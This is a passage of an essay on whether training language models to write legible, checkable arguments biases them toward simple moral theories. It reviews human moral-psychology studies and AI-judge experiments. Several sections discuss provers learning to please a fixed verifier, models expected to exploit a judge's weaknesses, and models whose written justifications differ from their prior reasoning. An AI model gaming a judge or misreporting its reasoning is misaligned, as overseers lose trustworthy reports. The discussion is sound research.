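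They did this with pairs of cases that differ in one respect. In one case, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge into the path of a runaway boxcar, which slows it and saves five people. You can change this case in three ways:

- Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from falling, but doesn't. If you think Evan did worse than Jeff, you are treating harm by action as worse than harm by omission.
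- Frank pushes the man off with his hands. If you think Frank did worse than Evan, you are treating harm by physical contact as worse.
- Dennis pulls a lever to divert the boxcar away from the five, and the lever also happens to drop a man in front of it on the other track. If you think Evan did worse than Dennis, your judgment fits the doctrine of double effect, because Evan harms the man as a means and Dennis only as a side effect.

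On a website, 332 people rated cases like these on a scale from forbidden to obligatory. The average ratings differed in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs, six for each principle, though one difference could have been due to chance. People then saw some of their own pairs of answers side by side and had to justify them. An explanation counted as adequate if it identified any factual difference between the cases that could account for the answers, even if it wasn't the one the researchers had in mind.

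| What people said about their own judgments | Action or omission | Contact or no contact | Means or side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave an adequate explanation | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Said they were unsure how to explain | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied that the cases differed morally | 2% | 13% | 17% |

This is the most direct human evidence that some moral principles are easier to articulate than others. The researchers asked people to explain only judgments that fitted a principle, so the failures can't be explained by people not sharing the principle. They also checked whether people struggled to explain judgments about means and side effects because they had rated the cases in those pairs more similarly. The gap between principles remained after the researchers controlled for this.

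The study therefore supports a modest version of the worry's second premise, that people can make a better written case for some positions than for others. For most people in the study, the doctrine of double effect was like the nurses' cues for infection before anybody had written them down. But the doctrine fits in a sentence, and philosophers have discussed it at length, so a language model that has read them can easily state it. Ross's way of weighing duties is harder to state, because no philosopher has put it into a sentence.

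The people in the last row of the table had rated two cases differently, but when asked why, they said there was no moral difference. They did this far more often with means and side effects than with actions and omissions. If such a person went on to rate the cases equally, her moral view would have changed because she couldn't defend it. The researchers didn't ask for new ratings, so we don't know how many people would have changed their ratings this way.

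Such a change might be an improvement. Most people could work out that physical contact had influenced them, but some then rejected it as a reason. One wrote that the view "is hard to justify now". Many philosophers would say this person had noticed a mistake. Giving reasons can lead people to recognize a bad principle or to discard a good one, and the table doesn't show which happened more often.

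In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), Hauser, Cushman and colleagues studied about 5,000 people. Most (89%) thought it permissible to divert a train from five people towards one, but only 11% thought it permissible to shove a man in front of the train to save the five. Of the 330 people who judged the two cases differently and gave a usable explanation, 70% failed to account for the difference. Another pair of cases was more closely matched, with both agents throwing a switch and only the role of the victim's death differing. Just 3 of the 23 usable explanations for that pair were adequate. The researchers had discarded many others, mostly because people had added facts to the story.

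Of the people who had read moral philosophy, 41% adequately explained the first pair, compared with 27% of the rest. But their verdicts were nearly identical to other people's, with 91% of them accepting diverting the train and 11% accepting shoving the man. In this sample, then, the group that was better at giving reasons didn't hold different positions, which is some evidence against the worry. However, these readers had chosen to study philosophy, and nobody had rewarded them for giving up verdicts they couldn't defend.

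A moral judgment can be hard to explain without being insightful. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinctions between action and omission, and between means and side effect, also affect people's nonmoral judgments. Their evidence suggests that these general habits of thought produce the moral judgments. A critic could say that people who judge harm less bad when it is a side effect are applying an ordinary way of sorting causes and intentions to a question where it may not belong.

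### Moral dumbfounding

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt used a more provocative case, in which an adult brother and sister decide to sleep together once. They use contraception, keep it secret and are both glad afterwards. Many people insist this was wrong but run out of reasons when an interviewer points out that the story rules out each harm they mention. Haidt called this moral dumbfounding. He concluded that people usually reach moral judgments by intuition and use reasoning mainly to justify them afterwards. Cushman, Young and Greene (2010), in *Our multi system moral psychology*, count such findings among the main reasons to doubt that moral judgment comes from conscious reasoning.

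Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that most people don't believe the story's claim that nothing bad will come of the act. People who think sex between siblings is likely to harm the siblings or their family have a good reason to condemn it, and they seem to lack one only because the interviewer has ruled that reason out.

Cushman and colleagues have a different objection. People can state a principle that fits their verdict, that it is wrong for siblings to have sex, but they can't give a further reason for the principle. The same people might be equally unable to say why harmful actions are worse than harmful omissions, although 81% of explanations invoking that sort of difference were adequate. A utilitarian asked why only the amount of good matters will eventually run out of reasons too.

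The reply from Royzman and colleagues matters for how a developer instructs a checker. A checker told to accept every stipulation in a thought experiment will reject "something would probably go wrong", even if that is the wisest thing to say about the real situation.

### Having to answer to somebody

In the jam and poster experiments, people gave reasons but didn't have to defend them to anybody. Researchers call the expectation of having to justify your judgment to others "accountability". Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of research to find out when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse.

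They concluded that having to give reasons improves thinking under fairly narrow conditions. Before people form an opinion, they need to know that they will have to justify it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. The audience should be reasonably well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reach their judgments. People who know the audience's opinion tend to drift towards it, and people who have already committed themselves tend to look for ways to defend what they said.

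People who think harder may still choose worse if the biased option is also the easiest to justify. For example, a shopper who has to explain her choice among three cameras may compromise on the middle one, because nobody can call it stingy or extravagant. The equivalent in ethics would be a hedged position, so pressure to justify an answer needn't favour a bold theory like act utilitarianism.

*Do the Right Thing* found something similar in an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information.

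Prover-verifier training meets some of the conditions for useful accountability better than others. The prover has to satisfy the verifier from the start, and when there is an answer key, the verifier is rewarded for accuracy. But every reward gives the prover information about which arguments the verifier rates highly. If the verifier never changes, the prover soon resembles an employee who knows exactly what the boss wants to hear. Replacing the verifier each round, as Kirchner and colleagues did, should help. Splitting the work between a solver and a translator creates a different problem, because the translator only defends an answer the solver has already chosen.

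*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research that emphasises the benefits of holding people accountable for how they decide rather than for how things turn out, but it also points out blind spots in that research. Managers can compare the two approaches over time by looking at results, but a developer training AI to do philosophy has to judge the process because there are no outcomes to judge.

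### From jam to ethics

Liking a jam depends on its taste, which most people have few words for. Philosophical positions are mostly in words already, so putting them into words may distort them less. Wilson and colleagues expect giving reasons to do little harm when the plausible reasons are also the real ones, as when people explain why they like a can opener. In *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, McMackin and Slovic (2000) found that giving reasons hurt people's performance on an intuitive task but helped on a more analytical one.

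Some philosophical work is analytical, such as working out what follows from utilitarianism, and people who write down their steps will probably do it better. Deciding whether the deathbed promise outweighs a slightly better use of the property is closer to judging a poster. The studies of taste give us more reason to worry about this second kind of work, though even there the comparison is loose.

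People and models also differ in how the change comes about. The women with the posters wrote down reasons once, for a few minutes, and Wilson and colleagues think their old preferences returned within weeks. In another study, people who analysed their reasons four times changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. In training, small shifts can add up over many rounds, and the model has no old preference to return to unless the developer keeps a copy of the earlier model. If models have the same bias, it could therefore be much larger than in people. But people may be biased because they can't see what drives their own preferences, and training a model by reward doesn't require it to introspect. We can't tell from the human experiments whether a developer's checker would have the same weakness.

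This research supports the three premises of the worry unevenly. The work on principles of harm supports the second, that some positions are easier to argue for than others. The jam and course experiments lend some support to the third, that ease of argument doesn't match the truth, but only for questions where expert judgment or later satisfaction can stand in for truth. None of this tests the first, which is about how the training rewards a model.

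The poster experiment could be adapted to ethics because it doesn't require knowing which answer is correct. Researchers could ask half of a group to write down their reasons before giving a verdict on the deathbed promise, then ask everybody for a verdict again a month later. If the people who gave reasons were more likely to side with the utilitarian at first and then drifted back, writing reasons would have moved them only temporarily. That wouldn't prove that the verdict they returned to was right, since people can return to a prejudice as easily as to an insight.

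## What language models do when they judge and make philosophical arguments

A developer who wanted to reward good philosophical arguments would probably leave most of the scoring to a language model, because people score slowly. Cooper and colleagues needed about 5 to 15 minutes to rate a short critique, and reinforcement learning can require many thousands of scores. So it matters how well models judge arguments, and whether their mistakes favour positions that are easy to state.

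### What counts as a good critique

In the dataset of rated arguments, each critique attacks a short text that defends some position. The critique's centrality score is how much of the position would fail if the claims it attacks were false. Its strength score is how fully it refutes those claims. Multiplying the two scores gives the share of the position that the critique refutes.

Suppose that, of Bob's two objections to utilitarianism, the trolley problem scores 0.9 for centrality and 0.4 for strength, while the problem of infinite amounts of good scores 0.2 and 0.95. (These numbers are ours.) Multiplying centrality by strength gives 0.36 for the trolley problem and 0.19 for the problem of infinite good, so the trolley problem ranks higher even though it rests on intuition. A judge who looked only at strength would prefer the objection about infinity. A scoring rule that also counts centrality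 can therefore give proper weight to an appeal to intuition, as long as the judge rates centrality accurately.

Correctness is the share of the critique's claims that are true. Clarity is whether a reader who makes an effort can work out exactly what the critique means. Clarity in this sense differs from legibility, because a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks for clarity even if it is hard to follow. Using these ratings as a reward would put little direct pressure on a model to write simply.

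A bare verdict, such as "Having thought about it, I judge that the promise weighs more," would still presumably score close to zero, however good the judgment behind it. A critique gets no credit for strength by reporting that most philosophers disagree with a position, and usually little by complaining that a claim lacks support without explaining what is wrong with it. To score higher, a follower of Ross would have to describe a case that leads readers to the same verdict, as Ross did with the two men dying alone together.

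Raters then have to decide how persuasive the case is. In a test on 52 critiques, several raters spent seven or eight hours discussing their scores in meetings, and only three large disagreements remained. One was over an appeal to intuition. The original text argues that lacking money doesn't make anyone less free, because only interference by other people can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed theirs at birth, and argues that it is odd to call only the second person unfree to walk. Emery Cooper gave this critique 0.35 overall, while three other raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Cooper's ratings cover nearly the whole dataset, so a model trained to match them would partly learn one person's reactions to cases like this.

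### How closely models match the raters

The first tests, in 2025, measured how often a model ranked two critiques of the same position in the wrong order, giving more weight to pairs that the human rater had scored far apart. The error was 0.173 for random guessing and 0.080 for GPT-5, the best model at the time.

Turning on a model's built-in "thinking" made little difference. In ten pairs of models with and without it, thinking reduced the error in six, increased it in three and left it unchanged in one, and most of the differences were small compared with the uncertainty. Cooper and colleagues suspect that developers train this kind of thinking mainly on mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions. If so, we should be cautious about hoping that legible writing learned from mathematics will carry over to philosophy, although judging an argument and writing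 one are different skills.

Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, made one of its worst mistakes when it scored the critique that the premise about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs contains an "ought". Human raters gave this critique almost no credit, but Opus 4 gave it 0.9. In its step-by-step analysis, the model wrote that the premise only describes what somebody believes, yet still concluded that it contained a hidden "ought". Laying out the steps didn't prevent the error, though it did make it easy to find, which is the purpose of legibility.

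Models have improved since then. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes an enlarged dataset of 1,461 critiques of 560 positions, with 2,140 ratings. Judging these critiques counts for 60% of the index, a test of consistency for 20%, and a test of reasoning about decision theory, the study of rational choice, for 20%. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, the score for judging critiques is the correlation between a model's overall ratings and the experts' ratings, multiplied by 100. Because human ratings are noisy, even an ideal judge would be expected to score only about 85.

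On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the whole index, 73.6, against an estimated ceiling of 91. The best scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that scores on the critiques will start to level off near their ceiling in about August 2027. A model at the ceiling would be a very convenient judge, but it would agree with these raters and share any biases they have, including any tendency to undervalue arguments from cases.

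The consistency test checks, for example, that a model doesn't give "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. A follower of Ross can pass a test like this without stating a rule. But consistency is easier for somebody who applies one rule to everything, even if the rule is false. A developer who rewarded consistency, instead of only measuring it, might therefore give short theories a small advantage.

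### Do model judges reward style?

*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* describes an attempt to build a cheap automatic judge from the ratings. The team trained Qwen 3.6-27B, a mid-sized open model, to predict the expert's score as a single digit without writing any reasoning first. Across five ways of splitting the data, training closed about half the gap between this model and the much stronger Claude Opus 4.8. In a follow-up on one split, longer training cut the error from 0.111 to 0.053.

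Before training, the judge model often gave high scores to bad critiques. Among critiques that the expert had scored at 0.1 or less, it gave at least 0.9 to 29% of those written by models, but to only 10% of those written by people. After training, it gave none of them a score that high.

This looks like a preference for the fluent, confident way that models write, but it could also come from how the dataset was built. Cooper and colleagues used model judges to help choose which model-written critiques to include, partly to find ones that would mislead such judges. That alone could make the model-written critiques more deceptive. The team also had the critiques reworded, and the judge's scores barely changed, either before or after training. So the judge wasn't simply responding to particular words, though it might still have been responding to something that survives rewording, such as a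 neat structure or an air of certainty.

In the same project, two models judged slightly more accurately when they reasoned step by step than when they gave a rating directly. Opus 4.8 had an error of 0.050 with reasoning and 0.065 without it, and the untrained Qwen model had errors of 0.100 and 0.108. Writing out reasons may therefore help a strong judge somewhat, but the judge seems to keep most of its ability without them.

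The team has not yet trained a model to write arguments that this judge rates highly. They see that as a natural next step and expect the model to find many ways to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The mathematics experiments also give good reason to expect this. The judge's low error on existing critiques offers little reassurance, because none of those critiques was written to fool it.

Format can also mislead a judge. In *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) took arguments from encyclopedia articles on three families of moral theory, gave models either the premises or the conclusion, and asked for the other. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 1, deducting for missing or wrong claims. Twelve models averaged only 0.39 to 0.51. When the team told models how many premises to list, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on the questions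 that asked for premises, and three other models improved by similar amounts.

Some of the original low marks resulted from how the judge graded. When the expected answer combined two claims, such as that deception and breaking promises are wrong, the judge could give zero to a model that listed them separately. Its marks agreed only moderately with a human's. If a developer used marks like these as a reward, a model would learn to lay out its claims the way the judge expects, and the training might favor positions that divide neatly into premises.

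Kierans and colleagues also found that when models had to supply a conclusion, removing the source text barely lowered their performance and often improved it. The models had apparently learned these standard arguments in training. The same test would be harder to run on Ross's way of weighing duties, because it has no standard list of premises to recover.

### The counterexample game

In *The Counterexample Game*, the philosopher Daniel Drucker and the linguist Kyle Mahowald had models build their own positions by repairing definitions, whereas the models discussed so far judged other people's arguments.

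They chose 20 concepts, including friend, game, lying and forgiving. Drucker wrote a simple starting definition for each one. A friend, for instance, was "a person you like who also likes you." One copy of a model then invented a counterexample, another repaired the definition, and the process repeated. In the longest runs, models from three companies took turns at random for 50 rounds.

The definitions grew from an average of 11 words to 95. Claude Opus 4.5 rated them slightly more accurate over the first two rounds, but their accuracy rating then stopped improving, and their conciseness rating fell from 4.9 out of 5 to 1.7. The models were instructed not to just list exceptions, but the longer definitions still ended up looking like lists. Part of the problem was that the critics' objections got worse. Opus 4.5 judged 48% of the counterexamples valid at the start and only 9% by the end,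 so many of the later repairs fixed problems that didn't exist.

These results fit the prediction that repeated criticism favours hedged, list-like positions over short ones, and they count against the idea that every process of written argument pushes models towards simple views. But as the definitions grew longer, they put more into words rather than preserving tacit judgment, and the model that rated them didn't rate them as any closer to the concept. People didn't rate the accuracy of the definitions, and nobody trained a model on the results.

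Drucker, Mahowald and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 of the counterexamples, taken from shorter runs in which Opus 4.5 played every role. On average, the five people accepted 32% of them, whereas Opus 4.5 accepted 60%. Of the 300 human verdicts, 108 differed from the model's, and in 96 of those the person rejected a counterexample that the model accepted.

The people and the model also explained their judgments differently. Opus 4.5 almost always quoted a specific clause of the definition and suggested how to refine it. The people more often gave a short verdict such as "classic!" or "seems totally fine", and they were more willing to say they weren't sure. One counterexample, meant to show that a definition of "game" was too narrow, described children playing make-believe with no fixed rules. Four of the five people didn't think this was a game, but the model accepted the counterexample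 and appealed to developmental psychologists and game theorists.

We suspect the model's style and its leniency are connected. A judge can justify accepting a counterexample by quoting the clause it seems to violate. It is often harder to explain why a definition is fine as it stands. A judge that has to give reasons might therefore accept too many objections. This is a guess, because Drucker and Mahowald didn't test whether Opus 4.5 would be stricter if it gave a verdict without an explanation.

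The study also doesn't establish that the people were right. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, pairs of people scored 0.10 to 0.38. The model's agreement with individual people was no worse, at 0.23 to 0.46. Someone who answered "Seems totally fine" may have been drawing on years of practice with a concept, or just answering quickly at the end of a long list.

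### Reasons given before and after a decision

In the experiments with posters and jams, giving reasons changed what people preferred. With models, researchers can also compare the reasoning before an answer with the explanation after it.

In *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?*, Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2025) tested language models on 640 versions of a dilemma in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two individuals or groups. The versions varied the number of people and details such as their age, sex and social status. Models either reasoned before deciding or decided and then explained their choice. A separate model sorted the reasons into 16 types, half of them consequentialist (appealing to results, such as the number of lives saved) and half deontological (appealing to duties, rights or fairness).

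The order did make a difference. Consequentialist reasons made up about 53% of the total when models reasoned first and about 61% when they explained a decision they had already made. (Samway and colleagues describe the reasoning before decisions as mostly deontological, but on this average it was close to evenly split.)

Whether models reasoned before or after deciding affected their decisions as well as the reasons they gave. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how reliably a model saved the larger group, models scored 0.79 when they reasoned first and 0.64 when they decided first. Since the explanations weren't always for the same choices, the difference between them doesn't establish that models decide on one basis and then justify themselves with tidier arguments about results. Models talked more about consequences when they decided first, even though they saved fewer lives. A model that saved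 one doctor instead of five criminals, for example, might cite the good the doctor would do in future, which counts as a consequentialist reason even though more people die. A developer therefore can't safely infer a model's position from the kind of reasons it gives.

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, avoided this problem by taking both texts from a single response. They gave nine models 200 ambiguous moral dilemmas. For the eight models whose reasoning was not encrypted, they compared the reasoning each produced before its verdict with the justification it then wrote for the reader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the main type of argument in each text.

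The most common type of argument weighed possible actions against a set of values, accounting for about 72% of the reasoning and 67% of the justifications. Arguments from consequences roughly doubled, from about 8% of the reasoning to 16% of the justifications. For every model, the type of argument changed between the two texts in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Some of these changes may be classifier errors, but random errors wouldn't explain the shift towards consequences.

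Henselmans and his co-authors call this "rhetorical recoding". They suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short piece of visible writing than values or care, because consequences involve specific people and outcomes. This explanation is untested. The recoding is the closest thing we have seen in language models to the difference between positions that are easy and hard to articulate, but the models kept the same verdict and changed only the argument for it. An argument from consequences also needn't be utilitarian, since Ross too thought there was a duty to do good. For two of the models, the researchers could see only the developer's summary of the reasoning, which may leave things out.

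If the explanation is right, a translator rewarded for convincing a verifier could keep the solver's verdict but replace its reasons with arguments from consequences.

Henselmans and colleagues also questioned the models about their arguments and had two of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score all the replies, including their own. The replies that scored lowest for supporting their conclusions were about as long as the best ones, but contained more words like "might" and "could" and expressed doubt more often. The model had usually qualified its claim without abandoning it.

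This complicates our prediction that critics favour hedged positions. A position that is qualified from the start may be hard to refute, but a model that adds qualifications under questioning can lose marks. The scoring didn't distinguish evasion from fair concession, so a model trained on it might learn to stop conceding points, even good ones.

### Whether more reasoning changes the verdict

If writing out reasons favoured certain positions, we might expect a model's verdicts to change when it reasons more. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, tested five models on 100 moral scenarios with their built-in thinking on and off (or, for one model, at its lowest setting). Each model answered three times in each mode, giving a yes-or-no verdict and naming the ethical theory it was relying on.

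Between 1% and 9% of the verdicts changed, depending on the model. The named theory changed more often, in 9% to 19% of the scenarios, but not in the same direction across models. DeepSeek-V3.1 used the utilitarian label in 43% of its answers without thinking and 48% with thinking. GPT-5.5 used both the utilitarian and deontological labels slightly more often with thinking, and the proportions hardly changed for the other three models.

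Much of this could be noise. Even within a single mode, a model's three answers to the same scenario named different theories in 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. The average amount of thinking per answer ranged from 33 tokens (short pieces of text) for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 2,639 for Qwen3.5, and a model can do little reasoning in 33 tokens. Still, if private reasoning alone pushed models strongly towards simple theories, we would expect some sign of it in these results, and we see none.

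Discussion between models has a clearer effect. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate, from 1 to 7, how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit others. Each model first gave ratings alone. Then two or three copies of it discussed the same dilemma for six rounds, tried to agree, and then rated it privately.

Groups of models were more accepting than single models of harming someone directly, such as pushing a person to save five. Their odds of giving a rating above any given point on the scale were about 1.8 times as high. All six models showed the effect, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three. Human groups also become more accepting of direct harm. Groups and single models did not differ significantly in dilemmas with indirect harm, such as pulling a switch.

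So models can argue themselves towards the verdict a utilitarian would give, even when no training or judge rewards them for it. One possible reason is that "five lives are more than one" is easy to repeat and build on in a discussion, while a reluctance to push someone is harder to develop over six rounds. If the reluctance is sound, that would be articulation bias. But the groups also wrote much more than the single models before giving their final ratings, and were told to reach agreement. Either difference could have contributed. Keshmirian and colleagues searched the discussions for features that make people more utilitarian, such as abstract language or a focus on harm, but these didn't explain the change. Their further tests suggest different causes in different models, so we rely only on the main result.

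### What training does to moral reasons

The comparisons in the last section kept the model the same, but Samway and colleagues compared models at different stages of training. They matched six "reasoning" models, which developers train to work through problems at length, with the most similar ordinary models. Five of the six reasoning models gave a larger share of consequentialist reasons than their counterparts, and all six were more likely to save the larger group.

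Some of the matched models differed in more than this kind of training, which relies heavily on problems with checkable answers. The researchers also told the ordinary models to reason step by step, but asked the reasoning models only for a decision and then examined the reasoning they had produced before giving it. These differences could have affected the result, so it is only tentative evidence that rewarding correctness in mathematics makes a model's ethics more consequentialist.

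Another comparison had a different result. It used four models whose developers had published versions from before and after training on people's preferences between answers. After this training, the three larger models gave more deontological reasons and the smallest gave more consequentialist ones, but all four became more likely to save the larger group. Training can therefore move a model's reasons and its decisions in different directions, so an experiment on legibility would have to measure both.

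### An experiment that would test the worry

We don't know of any experiment that trains a model to give legible arguments and then checks whether its philosophical positions have changed, though one may exist. Such an experiment wouldn't need new methods. Researchers could train copies of one starting model on the same mathematics problems in three different ways.

| Version | Training | Compare it with |
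|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Reward for right answers only | The starting model, to see what training on mathematics does by itself |
| Checkability | Reward for right answers that a weaker verifier accepts | The correctness version, to see what having to convince a verifier adds |
| Separate translator | The correctness version solves each problem, and a second copy learns to rewrite the solution for the verifier | The checkability version, to see whether splitting the work prevents a shift |

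Every version would then answer the same set of philosophical questions, none of them used in training. The deathbed promise could be one of these questions, with versions that vary the amount of good at stake.

Some of the questions should include a simple answer that isn't utilitarian. "Never break a promise", for example, is even shorter than act utilitarianism and gives the opposite answer about the dying friend. Without such questions, a drift towards simplicity would look the same as a drift towards utilitarianism, which can happen for other reasons, as the group discussions suggest. Before the training starts, people with no stake in the result could rate how easy each position is to state and defend. If the worry is right, the checkability version will move towards the positions rated easier, whatever theory they belong to.

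The researchers should also separate a model's skill from its opinions. The decision theory test in the Conceptual Reasoning Index already does this. Its 407 scored questions have right answers, while another 130 cover matters on which experts disagree, such as Newcomb's problem. In the standard version of that problem, you can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it expected you to take that box alone. Epoch AI doesn't score these questions but records how often a model's answers match evidential decision theory, which recommends taking only the closed box. If legibility training changed a model's opinions and also made it much better or worse at the scored questions, the change in opinion might just reflect the change in skill.

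The researchers should ask each question in at least three forms, requesting only a verdict, reasons followed by a verdict, or a verdict followed by reasons. If the model's verdicts shifted only when it had to give reasons, that would mean it had learned to write differently, and perhaps that users should ask for its verdict before its argument. A shift in all three forms would mean its position itself had changed. For the version with a translator, the researchers would also need to check whether the translator preserved the solver's verdict and reasons, because philosophy has no answer key that they could use to enforce this.

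The number of answers needed depends on how large a shift the researchers want to detect. In our earlier example, weak selection raised utilitarianism's share of the answers from 30% to 34%, and strong selection raised it to 76%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the shift by the usual statistical standard, they would need about 2,100 answers from each version for the small shift and about 15 for the large one. They would also have to repeat each kind of training several times, because two runs of the same training can leave a model with slightly different opinions.

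If the researchers found no shift, that would be reassuring about models that learn legibility from mathematics, but it would be little evidence about the effect of rewarding philosophical arguments directly. To test that effect, they could add a version trained to write arguments that score well with a judge like the one built from the expert ratings. This version should be free to choose which side to argue.

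Even a clear shift towards simple positions wouldn't prove that the training had made the advice worse. To test for that, the fixed set could include short positions that almost all philosophers now reject, such as logical positivism or the definition of justice as returning what one owes. If the checkability version became more willing to accept these too, it would be shifting towards simple positions even where they mislead. If it kept rejecting them and shifted only on open questions, the shift might be an improvement, but we couldn't tell from this experiment.

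## When simple and openly argued positions deserve to win

Training that moved a model towards act utilitarianism, or any other simple theory, might improve its advice. Some philosophers think their colleagues care too little about simplicity and trust too many reactions that nobody can explain. If they are right, part of what looks like articulation bias corrects these mistakes.

### A theory that fits too well

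Suppose that people's intuitions about moral cases are right 80% of the time, that each is right or wrong independently of the others, and that every case has a yes-or-no answer. If you test a theory against intuitions about 20 cases, even a true theory should match only about 16 of them. It would match all 20 only if every intuition were right, which has a probability of 0.8^20, or about 1%.

So a perfect match is a bad sign. There is a 99% chance that at least one of the 20 intuitions is mistaken, and a theory that agrees with all of them includes every mistake, an average of four. The true theory conflicts with the mistaken intuitions, so it appears to have four counterexamples on average.

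Someone could get a perfect match by adding an exception to the true theory for each of the four awkward cases. But exceptions usually apply to more cases than the ones that prompted them. Suppose these four exceptions also wrongly change the verdict in 5 of the next 20 cases.

| | Original intuitions matched | New intuitions matched | New cases it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, simple theory | 16 of 20 | about 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
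| Same theory with four exceptions | 20 of 20 | about 13 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

The patched theory gets 15 of the 20 new cases right and 5 wrong. It matches people's intuitions in about 13 cases, including 12 that it gets right and 1 in which people make the same mistake.

Williamson (2023), in *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, argues that philosophers often build patched theories. He compares these philosophers to a scientist fitting a curve to measurements. If the equation has enough adjustable numbers, the curve can pass through every point, including the faulty ones, but it then usually misses the next measurements badly. Scientists prefer an equation with few adjustable numbers, even if it fits more loosely, partly because a faulty measurement then stands out.

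Williamson's main example is the attempt to define knowledge. One simple definition is justified true belief, but in 1963 Edmund Gettier published counterexamples to it. In one of them, Smith has good evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, so Smith concludes that whoever gets the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he happens to have ten coins too. His belief was justified and true, but most people deny that he knew it. Philosophers spent decades adding clauses to the definition and finding counterexamples to the new versions. Williamson likens this to ancient astronomers adding circles upon circles to their model of the planets. He also doubts that people could use the word "know" so easily if its meaning were as complicated as the later definitions. The language models in the counterexample game did something similar to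 what these philosophers did.

Williamson still thinks that the simple definition of knowledge, justified true belief, is a bad theory. He conjectures that knowledge has no correct definition, so nobody has thrown one away. He requires anyone who blames the counterexamples on a heuristic to identify the heuristic, give independent evidence that people use it, show how it produces the verdict, and explain why the word "knowledge" refers to what the theory says it does despite people's verdicts.

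A utilitarian could try to meet this standard for the deathbed promise. The heuristic would be "keep your promises". People plainly use it, and following it means keeping this one. The last requirement is harder to meet, because the utilitarian would have to explain why "right" refers to whatever does the most good rather than to something closer to the way people use the word.

The 20-case example also depends on the errors being independent. If all four mistaken intuitions came from one shared habit of thought, that habit would probably mislead people about the new cases too. An exception that copied the habit could then keep matching intuitions perfectly while being wrong every time it applied. Williamson recognises that errors can be systematic, which is why he cares so much about heuristics. He observes in a footnote that an AI trained on a vast number of human verdicts might predict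 what people would say about new cases, but wouldn't reveal which verdicts are true. So if a model initially favours Ross's view because it has absorbed human judgments, it has probably absorbed some human mistakes as well.

### How much simplicity can prove

Powers, in *Moral Overfitting*, applies the argument to ethics, where philosophers routinely revise a principle when a case conflicts with it. The index to one book by the philosopher Frances Kamm lists 25 cases under the trolley problem, many of them with variations. In her Tractor Case, a trolley and a deadly tractor are both heading towards five people. If you turn the trolley, it will hit one other person, and hitting that person will stop the tractor. Powers would be slower to revise a theory over a case like this than over the one in which you push a man off a bridge, because the pushing case has a simple structure (harm one person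 to save several) and the tractor case needs extra details.

Powers nevertheless uses simplicity only to break ties between theories that are otherwise equally good. Some of the usual scientific checks don't carry over to ethics. A weather forecaster who predicted clouds can look up and see a clear sky, but nobody can check a verdict about a trolley problem by observation. In the table above, an ethicist can fill in the column for new intuitions but not the last one.

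Hanson argues in *Why Health is not Special* that the more error we expect in our moral intuitions, the simpler the principles we should prefer, and that if we distrust enough of those intuitions, we might end up with something as simple as utilitarianism. We can put rough numbers on this by comparing a true theory with a false one that gives the wrong verdict in 30% of cases. If intuitions are right 95% of the time, one clash with an intuition cuts the odds that a theory is the true one by a factor of about six. If they are right 80% of the time, a clash cuts the odds roughly in half, and at 60% it barely changes them. Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, similarly recommends judging a moral view by whole classes of cases instead of dismissing it over a few counterexamples.

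An unreliable intuition is weaker evidence for theories that agree with it, as well as against theories that conflict with it. If an intuition is 60% reliable, agreeing with it raises a theory's odds by only about a tenth. Distrusting intuitions therefore weakens the evidence against simple theories without adding any evidence for them. To conclude that utilitarianism is true, you must also believe that simple moral theories are more likely to be true in the first place, and then choose among them.

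In *Biting Bullets*, the philosopher Daniel Greco describes the choice in terms of what people want from a theory. "Bullet biters" follow a simple principle even where it leads to uncomfortable verdicts, while particularists can keep all their verdicts but can't explain them by general principles. On Greco's reading of Williamson, a theory can't explain anything unless we accept some discomfort. We think this is a good reason to develop simple theories and see how far they go, but a weaker reason for an AI to tell someone who has a promise to keep that one of those theories is true.

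### Prejudice and self-interest

Suppose you are the person in the deathbed case who would make better use of the property. You think it over and judge that the promise no longer binds you. Other people would be right to suspect this judgment, but they couldn't point to a faulty step in it. You could also abuse the utilitarian calculation by exaggerating the good you would do with the property, but the exaggerated figure would be on paper, where somebody else could dispute it.

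Prejudice can enter in the same way. Powers gives the example of Immanuel Kant, who held that you must never treat any person merely as a means. That principle doesn't distinguish between men and women, yet Kant accepted that husbands were superior to wives. Powers doesn't claim to know how Kant reached this view, but points out that you could get it by adding a clause to the principle to fit what people around him took for granted. The same clause would also justify inequality in incomes and public life. Here the simple principle, without the added clause, gives better answers than the judgments of the time.

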